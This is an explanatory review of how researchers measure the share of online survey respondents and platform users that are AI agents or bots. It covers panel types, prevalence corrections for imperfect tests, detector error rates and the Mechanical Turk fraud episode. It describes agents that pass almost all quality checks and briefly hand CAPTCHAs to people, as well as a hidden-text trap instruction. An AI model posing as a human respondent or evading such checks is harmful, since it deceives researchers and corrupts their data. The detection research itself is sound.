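# How many online respondents and platform users are AI agents: measurements and forecasts

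## What is being counted when someone reports a share of AI agents?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that carries out a task without a person choosing the steps. Agents can complete questionnaires, run social media accounts and fetch web pages. Pollsters, academic researchers and companies that carry web traffic have tried to measure how much of this activity comes from AI or simpler automation, and their figures range from less than 1% to about half. Part of the gap comes from imperfect tests for AI, but much of it arises because teams counted different things, such as survey answers or requests for web pages, and defined "AI" or "bot" differently.

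Surveys need the most explaining, because few people outside the trade know where the respondents come from.

### Where respondents come from

A probability panel recruits its members at random from a list of nearly everyone, which in the United States is usually the Post Office's file of residential addresses. The pollster invites randomly chosen households by post to join the panel and take occasional online surveys. The pollster knows the chance of drawing each address, but not the chance that the person who opens the letter will join, according to *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*, a 2023 report from Pew Research Center, which runs such a panel. The AI research group Epoch AI (2026) used a panel of this kind, Ipsos's KnowledgePanel, to poll 2,021 American adults in March 2026.

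People sign themselves up for an opt-in panel, often after seeing an advertisement or a website that offers rewards. Recruiting this way is much cheaper. Most of the worry about AI respondents concerns these panels, because anyone who can invent an identity can enrol.

First-party platforms, such as Prolific and CloudResearch Connect, sell access to opt-in respondents from a pool they maintain and check themselves. Each participant has a lasting account with a history the company can inspect. Marketplaces resell respondents from suppliers they do not manage. Cint describes a network of more than 800 suppliers in over 130 countries. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Andrew Mercer, 2026) tested ways of screening out bad respondents for the Pew Research Center. CloudResearch supplied the 11,114 respondents but had obtained them from Cint's Lucid Marketplace, according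 to Pew's methodology. Readers therefore can't tell from CloudResearch's name alone whether a study's sample came from the company's own pool.

Crowd work is the wider trade in small paid online tasks, including surveys. Its best-known site was Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005 and, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026), paid people a few cents at a time for work that computers could not do. Amazon also called it a marketplace, meaning that customers posted tasks and workers picked the ones they wanted. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon and colleagues, 2026) compared ten platforms and found nearly all its suspected agents on Mechanical Turk. Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026) gives 30 September 2026 as the date of the site's permanent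 closure, so nobody can repeat that measurement.

Many health and social researchers use none of these companies and instead publish a survey link that works for anyone who has it. Willard-Grace, Klima and colleagues (2026), in *Using Epidemiological Test Diagnostics to Select Fraud Detection Methods*, wanted to give each Californian caregiver in their survey a single-use link. The 17 family centres helping them could not fit such links into their mailing-list software, so each centre sent out one generic link, with a $30 gift card for completing the survey. The team classed 905 of its 2,220 records as fraudulent. Madola, DeWitt and colleagues (2025), in *Attack of the bots*, put a QR code on flyers in North Carolina clinics and community sites and offered $10. They received 13 responses in six months. Then, on 24 February 2023, the link appeared on social media, and over 500 responses arrived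 in one hour.

Money explains much of this. Surveys typically pay a fixed sum per questionnaire. Prolific pays every participant in a study the same base reward however long each one takes, and requires researchers to pay at least $8 an hour, based on the median completion time. A 15-minute study at that minimum pays $2, so someone who finishes in three minutes earns at a rate of $40 an hour. Software can easily work that fast, and it can run several accounts at once. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on AI and bogus respondents (2026) gives a hypothetical case in which five AI accounts, each taking 200 surveys a day at $1 a survey, earn their owner $30,000 a month. A member of Pew's own panel has one account and takes fewer than two surveys a month, at an average of $11 each, so a cheat there could earn about $22 a month.

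The answers go to academics, newspapers, governments and companies testing products. News organisations have had to retract stories that rested on opt-in polls, according to the same Pew interview. AI developers are also customers. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) describes Mechanical Turk as a source of human data and labour for AI projects. Its closure also removed its workers from two Amazon services, one for data labelling and one for human review.

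### Scripted bots, assisted answers and agents

A scripted bot is a program that fills in forms, posts or fetches pages by following fixed rules, without a language model. Such bots are as old as online surveys and often leave obvious signs. In the North Carolina survey, 24 respondents used exactly the same words, all within one minute, to describe how dating apps made them feel. Even so, Madola and colleagues could not rule out "survey farms", groups of real people, often overseas, who fill in questionnaires for money whether or not they qualify.

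An AI-assisted response comes from a person who used a chatbot to write or choose the answer. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, note that some participants do this innocently, to translate the instructions or improve their wording, while others do it to save effort or earn more.

An AI agent completes the whole survey. It reads the page, clicks through the consent form, ticks the boxes and writes the open answers. Rilla and colleagues point out that such tools can also briefly hand control back to a person when they reach a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep programs out.

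Counting flagged survey responses as AI agents can give the wrong answer. The responses that Gordon and colleagues flagged were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension. When the team gave the same survey to three chatbots, the chatbots did better than the human participants on nearly every measure. Andrew Gordon, a researcher at Prolific, therefore told Retraction Watch (*Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, 2026) that the flagged responses probably came from old-fashioned scripted bots.

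Another category, bogus respondents, includes any person or machine that gives false or careless answers. Mercer reports three figures from one sample of 11,114 respondents, surveyed in November 2024, and each could be reported as the share of fake respondents, depending on the definition. In that sample, 18% made at least one nearly impossible claim, such as having visited the International Space Station, nearly half failed at least one check in a commercial screening service, and 1% wrote an open-ended answer that looked like AI text. Mercer adds that these were the easy ones to spot and that subtler cases may have been missed.

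The most useful attempt to sort out AI involvement in particular is by Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*. They were answering Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College whose survey-taking agent passed 99.8% of standard quality checks, and they argue that he and others run together three situations:

- A person takes the survey and gets help from a chatbot, usually on the open questions.
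- A person gives an agent the link to a survey, and the agent completes it.
- An agent lives inside a managed panel. It holds an account there, finds surveys and completes them, with no person involved.

On their reading, Westwood's experiment shows what an agent can do when given a survey link, but is little evidence about an agent that stays in a panel. That agent would need an account with a believable history. In survey after survey, it would also have to pass checks on its device and past behaviour, and evade software that looks for odd patterns across the whole pool of participants. PNAS, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected their reply in May 2026, and they then posted it as submitted. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Those ties matter when judging their reassurance about platforms, but much less when judging the distinction between the two situations,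 which is sound.

The distinction between simple completion and embedded agents is less clear in one case, however. Suppose a real person with a verified Prolific account and two years of good behaviour starts handing each study to a browser agent. This counts as simple completion because a person supplies the link, but the agent now has the identity and account history that an embedded agent would struggle to acquire. The difficulty of building an embedded agent therefore does not limit how many answers in a managed panel come from agents. It does limit how easily such agents can multiply, since each one needs a real account holder.

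Rilla and colleagues use different categories. Their "full delegation" covers any agent that completes a study, whether or not a person launched it. "Partial mediation" means chatbot help, and there is no clear cutoff between the two. Their third category, "spillover", covers people who behave differently because they expect AI to be present. A share of AI answers cannot include spillover, because those answers come from humans. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a 2026 journal article, adopts the same categories and discusses when AI help should stop counting as contamination. For example, researchers studying how people write job applications today might well want to allow chatbot help.

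### Accounts, posts, answers, requests

Even once "AI agent" is defined, the share depends on whether accounts or posts are counted. Suppose a platform has 1,000 accounts. The 980 ordinary accounts each post once a day, and the 20 automated ones each post 30 times a day, which makes 980 ordinary posts and 600 automated ones. Automated accounts are then 2% of accounts but make about 38% of posts (600 of 1,580), and a report could correctly give either figure as the automated share.

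The share also depends on the unit being counted. If one person runs all 20 automated accounts, then 1 of the 981 people on the platform, about 0.1%, runs bots. If each automated post gets a tenth as many views as an ordinary one, automated posts account for about 6% of views.

The general rule is short. Write *p* for the automated share of accounts and *k* for how many times more often those accounts post. The automated share of posts is then

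*pk* / (*pk* + 1 − *p*).

If 2% of accounts are automated (*p* = 0.02) and they post on average 30 times as often as other accounts (*k* = 30), 38% of posts are automated. But 38% of posts would also be automated if *k* were 1 and 38% of accounts were automated, or if *k* were 300 and only 0.2% were. The share of posts is therefore almost no guide to the share of accounts unless *k* has been measured. Measuring *k* is hard because it requires first knowing which accounts are automated.

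The same thing happens in surveys. In Pew's hypothetical case, one person uses five accounts to submit 1,000 completed surveys a day. A panel company that counts members would record five suspect accounts, while its clients would receive all 1,000 surveys.

The share also depends on the denominator. Willard-Grace and colleagues found 905 fraudulent records, which were 41% of all the records they received but 58% of those left after they excluded incomplete, ineligible and duplicate records for their analysis. Both figures are shares of records, not people. The team attributed the fraud to software that submits many records at once, and the number of people who ran it is unknown.

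Even reputable organisations use shares of internet traffic as evidence about survey respondents. NORC's *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026), a literature review from a research institute at the University of Chicago, opens with an estimate from the security company Imperva that bots account for nearly half of global internet traffic, and its conclusion cites the figure again as a reason to think the usual survey defences insufficient. Traffic figures such as Imperva's, or those of the network company Cloudflare, measure what passes between programs and websites. A search engine's crawler may fetch thousands of pages an hour without ever answering a survey. The survey studies cited in the review support its concern better. Several found that more than nine in ten responses to an openly advertised survey were fraudulent. But those are shares of responses to particular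 open links, and they do not apply to a panel that people can join only by invitation.

### Can happen and does happen

Showing that an AI agent can take a survey unnoticed does not show that agents are taking surveys in large numbers. Rothschild and colleagues argue that the "existence of risk" is not yet an "existential risk", and they want direct tests of whether agents can maintain an identity on a real platform, under its scrutiny, at a scale that would affect results. Gordon and colleagues looked for agents on the platforms themselves and, outside Mechanical Turk, detected them in 1% of responses or fewer. Prolific paid for that study and built the detector. Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders cannot verify the result because the company has not released the tool.

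If an agent passes nearly every standard quality check, a count based on those checks will be near zero whether the panel has no agents or is full of them. Westwood's demonstration therefore gives no estimate of how many agents there are, but it does mean that a low count from standard checks can't show there are few. Gordon and colleagues avoid this problem by using a new kind of check, which examines the software environment in which the survey is running. The accuracy of their count depends instead on how well that check detects agents it was not tested on.

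## How can a share be estimated when no test for AI is perfect?

Every test for AI misses some AI cases and flags some human ones. A test's sensitivity is the share of AI cases that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of human cases that it flags. With good measurements of both, researchers can use the share of all cases flagged to estimate the true share that are AI, called the prevalence.

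Suppose a survey collects 1,000 answers, 20 of them (2%) from agents, and the researchers run a test with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 3%. The test flags 18 of the 20 agents and about 29 of the 980 people. About 47 answers (4.7%) are therefore flagged, and only about 38% of those came from agents. Reporting 4.7% as the AI share would more than double the true figure. Deleting every flagged answer would also remove the answers of about 29 people.

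The flagged share is a mixture of agents caught and people wrongly flagged:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the example, (4.74% − 3%) / (90% − 3%) = 2%. The formula estimates the share of answers that came from agents, but it can't identify which ones. Statisticians call it the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper, and it is a standard way to estimate how common a disease is.

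When AI answers are rare, the estimate depends mostly on the false-positive rate. With the same 4.74% flagged, a false-positive rate of 2% would give an estimate of 3.1%, and a rate of 4% would give 0.9%. Sensitivity matters much less. If it were 70% instead of 90%, the estimate would rise only to 2.6%. If the false-positive rate is higher than the flagged share, the formula returns a negative number, which researchers usually replace with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the formula to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers made similar comments, set the estimate to zero whenever its classifier flagged fewer than 3.2% of pairs.

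Epidemiologists faced this problem in 2020, when a survey in Santa Clara County, California, measured Covid-19 infection at 1.5% using a test with a false-positive rate of about 0.5%. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) reanalysed the data and found that the distribution of plausible values for the true share had a second peak at zero. Testing more residents would not have settled the question, because uncertainty about the test's error rates stays in the estimate however large the survey is (*Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity*, 2020). Likewise, a company that calibrates an AI check on a hundred people cannot remove that uncertainty by running the check on a million respondents.

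### What each kind of evidence picks up

*Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) compared seven ways of detecting agents in a single survey. Prolific recruited 125 people with its highest approval ratings and had five agents complete the survey 25 times each. The last column below applies each method's error rates to a survey in which 2% of answers come from agents.

| Method | Agents flagged | People flagged | Agents among those flagged |
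|---|---|---|---|
| Attention checks | 32% | 14% | 4% |
| Consistency checks | 30% | 15% | 4% |
| Questions people should not be able to answer | 47% | 31% | 3% |
| Visual illusions and similar tasks | 100% | 29% | 7% |
| reCAPTCHA score | 96% | 7% | 22% |
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 4% | 32% |
| Prolific's browser check | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Attention checks, such as an instruction to select "strongly agree", are meant to catch people who aren't reading, and most agents pass them. CloudResearch's *AI-Agent Detection in Survey Research*, a company white paper from December 2025, reports that 91.6% of agent responses passed all four of its traditional checks, against 88.4% of human ones. Used as an AI test, those checks would flag 8.4% of agents and 11.6% of people. The formula divides by the difference between these two rates, which is negative here, so the result is meaningless. Even with Gordon's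 figures, where the two rates are 18 points apart, a one-point error in the false-positive rate would move the estimated share by more than five points.

Some researchers instead write questions that models and people tend to answer differently. In Gordon's test, no agent passed all three visual tasks, but nearly a third of the people failed at least one. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) asked 250 paid participants for the shape of a red ball. Most of the answers they suspected of coming from a chatbot said "sphere" or "spherical", while most others said "round" or "circle". A university laboratory that studies body image and eating disorders reports in *Initial Attempts to Detect or Screen Out AI Responses Prove Elusive* that ChatGPT's agent still behaved differently from people on video tasks, online games and open-ended questions. Such differences depend on the weaknesses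 of particular models, so a test's sensitivity may be much lower next year than it is this year.

Records of typing and pasting mainly catch people who have a chatbot open in another window. The tool in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* flags participants who paste text or press too few keys for the length of their answer, and the researchers then check by hand whether the person could have typed it. This is good evidence that the text came from somewhere else, but the source could be another person or the participant's own notes. The estimate also depends heavily on how strict the rule is. Rilla and colleagues saw 45% of participants copy or paste something on one page of a pilot study, which is at best an upper limit on chatbot use. Xu and Malkin found at least one copy or paste in 30.7% of responses and thought that too common to mean much. They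 flagged only participants who had both copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted in at least ten words from outside, or who had pasted something for every open question.

Paste records miss chatbot help with questions that need no typing, such as ratings and multiple choice. That is a large gap, since Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, found such help in about half of chatbot-assisted submissions.

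Mouse records can help detect AI agents. In Gordon's test, people moved the mouse about 85 times per page and most agents 6 to 10 times, although he warns that the right cut-off changes with every survey. Mouse records are little use for detecting a person who uses a chatbot, because that person still does the clicking. Xu and Malkin counted about 72 clicks from suspected chatbot users and 69 from everyone else. The suspected users had a longer median time, 607 seconds against 372, though the difference was not statistically significant.

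Prolific's browser check examines the software environment rather than the answers. It works on every type of question, including tick boxes, but can't distinguish a scripted bot from an AI agent. It also isn't suited to catching people who enter a chatbot's answers by hand. Prolific has another check for that, which it says has a precision of 98.7% (98.7% of the answers it flagged in testing were AI-written) and a false-positive rate of 0.6%. Precision depends on the share of AI answers in the test set. If AI wrote only 2% of answers and the check caught 90% of those, the same false-positive rate would bring precision down to about 75%.

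Google's reCAPTCHA scores each visitor from 0 (probably a bot) to 1 (probably a person), and the researcher picks the cut-off. Gordon used 0.9. Rilla and colleagues used 0.7, and 2.7% of their participants fell below it. They also hid an instruction in white text that people can't see but software can read. Sixteen participants followed it, and only two had low reCAPTCHA scores. Either the two methods catch different things or many of their flags are wrong, and researchers can't tell which without knowing who was a bot.

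Text classifiers are programs trained on labelled examples of human and AI writing. Their false-positive rates can be measured on text written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which is almost certainly human. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran two commercial detectors on old application essays and found very low false-positive rates for the label "AI". For one of them, GPTZero, also counting "mixed" verdicts and accepting lower confidence raised the rate about tenfold. Survey answers are harder to classify, because a sentence or two provides little evidence. A new browser check can't be tested this way unless someone saved the same technical data years ago.

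Asking people directly whether they used AI usually gives too low a figure. All 150 of Xu and Malkin's Prolific participants said they had not, although the paste rules had flagged 8% of those who took the basic version of the survey. Careless respondents raise the figure, since someone who clicks at random will say yes about half the time.

A list experiment estimates how many people have done something they may be embarrassed to admit. Researchers show one random group a list of harmless statements and ask only how many are true. Another group gets the same list plus the sensitive statement, for example "I have used ChatGPT or another AI tool to help complete a Prolific study." If the averages are 1.20 and 1.34, about 14% of people must have counted the extra statement, but researchers can't tell which people did. *Confidence interval for the sensitive fraction in Item Count Technique model*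 (2024) traces the method to Miller in 1984 and notes that anyone for whom every statement is true reveals the secret by giving the maximum count. *Hidden Topics* (2026), which applies list experiments to language models themselves, states the assumptions that the extra statement doesn't change how people answer the others and that people report the total truthfully.

A list experiment, which asks people only how many items on a list are true of them, gives a less precise estimate than a direct question. Sehgal and colleagues asked 504 Prolific workers directly whether they had used AI, and 11.3% said yes (95% confidence interval 8.7% to 14.3%). A list experiment with 1,996 others gave an estimate of 14.2%, with a wider interval of 9.7% to 18.7%, even though each person answered two lists. The difference between the two estimates was not statistically significant, so either few people lie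 about this or the list was too noisy to show it. Random clicking is at least as much of a problem as with a direct question. Someone who picks a count at random averages 1.5 on a list of three items and 2 when AI use is added as a fourth. If a tenth of the sample did that and nobody had used AI, the experiment would still report 5%. Sehgal and colleagues tried to prevent this by requiring people to pass a counting exercise before they started. List experiments don't help to count agents, because an agent's answers need not be true of anyone.

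The most direct evidence on chatbot help comes from matching chat histories to work records. Sehgal and colleagues collected both from 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly. In 1.76% of 712,930 submissions, the worker had messaged ChatGPT between starting and finishing the study. Many of those chats were unrelated to the study, so the researchers used a language model to classify them. By its classification, ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in 1.00% of submissions. The lead author labelled 100 of the overlapping cases by hand, and 88 of those labels matched the model's.

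This method misses the use of other chatbots, which 76.5% of the donors also used more than once a month. It also misses people unwilling to hand over their records. Even among 767 workers who had already donated their ChatGPT histories once, only 425 supplied their Prolific records. On the other hand, choosing weekly ChatGPT users probably pushes the estimate above the average for Prolific. Sehgal and colleagues say they don't know which effect is larger. People running fake accounts with AI agents are unlikely to volunteer, so the result provides almost no information about agents.

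### Where the error rates come from

Prolific's browser check flagged all 125 surveys that agents completed and none of the 124 that people completed, according to Retraction Watch. Its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 2.4%, at 95% confidence, because at that rate the chance of seeing no false flags among 124 people would be 0.976¹²⁴, or about 5%. The general shortcut is the rule of three, which says that when a test makes no errors in *n* independent trials, its error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence.

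For 124 people the limit is 3/124, or 2.4%. If the false-flag rate were that high, the 100% in the last row of the table would fall to 46%, so more than half of the flagged respondents would be people. To lower the limit to 0.5%, Prolific would have to test 600 people with no false flags.

The rule also gives an upper limit of 2.4% on the share of agents the check misses, but that limit is too low. The 125 agent surveys came from five agents that each ran 25 times, and repeated runs of the same agent are hardly new trials. If each agent is counted once, the check caught five out of five, which is compatible with missing up to 45% of agent types. Even that limit assumes the five were a random sample of the agents people use, but Prolific chose them and built one itself.

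All detectors share this last problem, because designers can only test on the AI they know about. CloudResearch reports that its system caught 100% of 500 or so agent responses with under 1% false positives, but CloudResearch also ran the agents, and the white paper doesn't mention testing the finished model on fresh responses. The effect has been measured for text detectors. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) used an open version of the Pangram detector whose average sensitivity on fully AI-written English was 0.899. When they dropped a benchmark related to its training data, the average fell to 0.725. They calculate that using the higher figure would have understated the AI share by roughly 20%.

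*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* reports that its browser check flagged at most 1% of responses outside Mechanical Turk. False positives can only raise that figure, so for the true share to be 10%, the check would have to miss at least nine in ten agents. That would require a serious blind spot, since a slight overestimate of the check's detection rate could not account for so many misses.

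Measured false-positive rates tend to be too low, because the people used to calibrate a test are often more careful than the people who later take it. Gordon used workers with the highest approval ratings. Xu and Malkin ran a pilot with 88 student volunteers, none of whom showed some habits common among online workers, such as browsing other websites in the middle of a survey. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, 2.4% of people tested in person failed a set of AI tests, compared with between 6% and 41% of respondents on seven online platforms. If online workers fail as rarely as the people tested in person, at least 3.7% of respondents on the platform with the lowest failure rate were agents. If hurried paid workers fail 6% of the time, that platform may have had no agents.

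A text detector's false-positive rate can differ greatly from the rate it was calibrated to. Visokay and colleagues set their main detector to flag 1% of human texts on standard benchmarks. On real web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The false positives clustered within websites, which suggests that page templates triggered them.

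The last bias is commercial. Prolific and CloudResearch benefit from a low count of agents on their platforms, but they also offer detection tools, so they benefit when the threat looks serious and the tools look perfect. In its white paper, CloudResearch calls agents an "existential threat" and reports 100% detection a few paragraphs later. The companies' numbers are still worth using, and nobody else has such detailed records of what participants do, but the tools should also be tested independently of the vendors. In slides presented at a market-research event in Chicago in April 2026, DeLuca (2026) describes a planned contest that would do this. Outsiders would submit agents, companies would submit detection tools, and judges at MIT would hold the key to which responses came from 500 people and which from 500 runs of each agent. Catching more agents and flagging fewer people would count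 equally. However, the people would be verified through CloudResearch's Connect panel, so the contest may still understate how often a tool flags ordinary paid workers.

### Estimating a whole collection at once

Researchers can estimate the share of AI-written texts in a collection without judging each one. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), Liang and co-authors developed a way to do this for peer reviews, the reports that experts write on papers submitted to a conference. They gave a language model the same instructions that human reviewers get and had it write reviews. They then measured how often each word appeared in the human and AI reviews, tested the method on mixtures with a known AI share, and applied it to real reviews.

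Suppose a word appears in 1 of every 1,000 human sentences and 60 of every 1,000 AI sentences. If it appears in 6.9 of every 1,000 sentences in a new collection, the AI share is (6.9 − 1) / (60 − 1), or 10%. This is the same correction formula, with the word serving as a very insensitive test. The word can't show whether a particular writer used AI, but its frequency over thousands of sentences helps estimate the overall share.

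The full method uses many words at once. For each sentence, it calculates how probable the words would be if a person had written them (*H*) and if AI had (*A*). If the AI share is α, the sentence's probability is (1 − α)*H* + α*A*, and the estimate is the α that makes the whole collection most probable. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that, by this method, AI had substantially changed or written an estimated 6.5% to 16.9% of the review text at four AI conferences in 2023 and 2024, depending on the conference.

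Elazar and Antoniak (2026) later found, in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, that the method is sensitive to ordinary differences in style. They ran it on computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT. The method attributed 13.1% of review papers and 1.9% of other papers to AI, while the commercial version of Pangram flagged none. They used the two percentages as false-positive rates in the correction formula, one for each type of paper.

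Wu and Yao (2026), in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, did a similar check on journal abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, comparing fields and countries. The average estimate was 4.4%, but it was below 1% in mathematics and physics and 17% in economics and the humanities. It was about 9% for the United States and 1% or less for Russia. The estimate for economics was high because economists' own writing was more like ChatGPT's. When Wu and Yao built a separate word list for each combination of country and field, the spread between groups fell by about two-thirds, though the average stayed at 4% to 5%. Comparisons of AI use between groups are therefore unreliable unless someone has measured each group's baseline.

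Baselines also become outdated. Rilla and colleagues cite evidence that people's speech has changed since ChatGPT came out, and Xu and Malkin note that people now use more words typical of chatbots. If so, a false-positive rate from 2021 is too low for 2026, and the corrected share comes out too high.

Visokay and colleagues combined most of these corrections in one statistical model of 5.1 million web pages. It uses the Pangram detector and a second detector that works differently, measures false positives on pages from before 2022 separately by language group, type of website and length of text, and allows the error rates to change afterwards. The model assumes that the two detectors make their mistakes independently. On 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, both detectors flagged 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. On AI-written text, however,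 they tended to miss the same passages. A pass from both detectors is therefore weaker evidence of a human author than the model assumes, so its estimate that about 24% of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026 is probably a little low.

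## How much bad survey data came from people and not from bots?

People gave false answers to surveys long before anyone could automate the responses. In the 1970s, 4% of respondents in one study said they had used a drug that the researchers had made up. In a large American study of teenagers that began in 1994, 253 people reported using an artificial limb for more than a year, but interviewers who later met them could confirm only two. *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?* by Litman, Rosen and colleagues (2023) describes both cases. A test for AI that looks for careless or dishonest answers will also flag people like these, so researchers need to know how common they are before counting everyone it flags as AI.

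### The bot scare on Mechanical Turk

In August 2018, researchers who recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk began to see gibberish in open answers, random answers to other questions and clusters of responses from impossible locations, including a lake in Kansas. About half the studies in top psychology journals then relied on the site. In *A Front Row Seat to the Data Quality Crisis in Online Research*, Aaron Moss recalls that *Wired* and *New Scientist* ran stories blaming bots within weeks. Moss had just joined CloudResearch, whose only product at the time helped researchers collect data on Mechanical Turk.

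In *After the Bot Scare*, published that September, Moss and his colleague Leib Litman tested the bot theory. They had traced about sixty of the suspicious locations to server farms, buildings full of computers that people can connect through to hide where they are. They emailed 560 workers who had submitted more than 80% of their tasks through server farms. About 140 replied, and the researchers compared them with 100 ordinary workers. Everyone in both groups passed Google's reCAPTCHA and a honeypot, a form field that people can't see but a simple script will fill in. Most of the server-farm workers failed a short test of English, and as a group they took nearly twice as long over the survey, which would be odd for a program written to earn money quickly. When shown a picture of an eggplant and asked to name it, 89% of the server-farm workers wrote "brinjal", the Indian-English word, while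 95% of the others wrote "eggplant". Moss and Litman concluded that the server-farm workers were people, probably in India.

CloudResearch had just introduced a tool for blocking server farms, so it stood to gain from this conclusion, but a separate team reached a similar one. In *The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis*, Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues (2020) audited 38 of their own surveys, with 24,930 respondents, and ran two new studies with 2,010 more. They found that respondents who were abroad or hiding their location had become much more common, and that the problem probably went back years. They found little evidence of a notable number of bots.

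Researchers still blamed bots. In 2022 the psychologists Webb and Tangney reported that, of 529 respondents to their mental-health questionnaire on Mechanical Turk, they could accept only 14 (2.6%) as human. They blamed "bots and bad data". They wrote that they had not assessed Mechanical Turk as a whole, but many readers took the figure to describe the whole platform.

Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers*, examined the exclusions. Of the 529 people, 329 never took the survey because they were ineligible or failed a quiz about the consent form, and another 44 gave up partway. The 14 valid respondents were therefore 9% of the 156 who finished, which is still very low but more than three times the published figure.

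Many of the failures also look ordinary compared with those of people in a laboratory. About 40% of eligible respondents failed the consent quiz, compared with roughly 25% to 45% in face-to-face studies, depending on how hard the question is. About 10% of those who reached the end failed the attention checks. The usual rate in person is 14% to 18% for motivated or supervised participants and up to 28% for unmotivated ones. Webb and Tangney also rejected people for repetitive answers to open questions that asked for at least 20 sentences in total. Some of those people had written that they would get married or buy a car, which Cuskley and Sulik consider likely events for people in their early twenties. The task probably paid about $6 for up to 50 minutes.

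None of this proves that the rejected respondents were people. Cuskley and Sulik say the odd answers could have come from bots or from "the last gasp of thoroughly bored participants". They argue that the checks could not tell these apart, so Webb and Tangney had no grounds for blaming bots. A second published reply, *Too Anecdotal to Be True?*, also blamed the poor data on how the pair had designed the study and collected responses. Cuskley and Sulik do, however, cite an estimate that about 40% of unfiltered Mechanical Turk workers gave data of unacceptable quality.

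### Who the suspected bots were

The fullest evidence about who gave the bad answers comes from Jaffe, Moss and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots Ruining Social Science Are Not Bots at All*. They ran four studies over five years on several platforms, including Mechanical Turk and the Lucid marketplace, and traced most of the bad data to fraudulent users outside the United States. Litman and several of his co-authors have worked for CloudResearch.

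The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a comparison of Mechanical Turk workers who had a record of good data with workers who had a record of bad data. When asked to name pictured objects that have different names in American and Indian English, 96% of the workers with bad records gave the Indian-English names. These workers also showed anchoring, a human habit of letting an irrelevant number pull a guess towards it. Those who had first seen a low number guessed a lower height for Mount Everest.

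Workers with bad records said yes far more often than no. *Data Quality*, a chapter of a textbook by Moss, Litman and Robinson, illustrates this with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people. Among workers with good records, 75% would pull a lever that diverts it and kills one person, but only 29% would push a man off a bridge to stop it. Among workers with bad records, 91% would pull the lever and 88% would push the man.

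Money probably explains the habit of answering "yes". Many commercial surveys open with questions such as whether the respondent drinks a certain soft drink, and anyone who gives the wrong answer is sent away unpaid. But a script that always ticked "yes" would produce the same trolley results, so yes-saying is weak evidence that a person answered. Anchoring and typed Indian-English words are better evidence, because a program following fixed rules would be unlikely to produce them by accident.

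The video interviews are even stronger evidence. CloudResearch offered suspicious workers $25 to join a call. On the first call, Moss saw several men in a dimly lit room full of computers. They spoke too little English for a conversation, so he typed his questions. The next day he launched another interview that excluded the account he had just spoken to, and the same men appeared. The company went on to hold hundreds of these calls with people in India, Bangladesh, Nigeria, Venezuela and elsewhere, and more than one interviewee said their favourite thing to do in New York was to visit the Grand Canyon.

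A person who appears on camera could still be using a script to answer surveys, so the interviewers asked people to share their screens and fill in a survey while they watched. Moss and colleagues report that the interviewees claimed to have recently bought homes in McMullen, Alabama, a town of 32 residents, and to have travelled with cruise lines that do not exist. These people were answering by hand, yet they gave the same kind of nonsense that had looked automated. The interviewers could watch only workers who accepted the invitation, so the interviews can't show what share of all bad accounts had a person filling in the answers.

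The naming test has limits too, since a respondent who passes this kind of test may still be abroad. In *Fraudulent responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Ryan (2020) showed 28 suspicious respondents an eggplant and let them choose its name from a list of four. All 28 picked "eggplant". Another team surveyed workers in India for *Anomalous responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, and 26% passed the questions researchers use to detect foreign workers.

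### The trade in accounts

Many studies on Mechanical Turk were open only to workers in the United States, so American accounts were valuable. Litman's team found Facebook posts offering worker IDs for sale or rent. One Reddit guide explained how to lend an account to someone abroad and split the earnings, which it put at more than $400 a month. Others offered training. One man ran a paid course, and a YouTube channel based in Bangladesh, with 44,000 followers, taught viewers to pose as Americans by renting US phone numbers and routing their connections through the United States.

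Panel companies may have taken part as well. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New Hampshire accused two market-research panels of deliberately having click farms abroad answer surveys meant for Americans. The alleged fraud cost customers more than $10 million.

This trade matters for AI because people already sell the kind of established account that an agent would need on a managed platform. Sean Westwood, who built the survey-taking agent described earlier, told the Association for Psychological Science that account sellers could have sophisticated tools, but the interviews found people typing the answers themselves.

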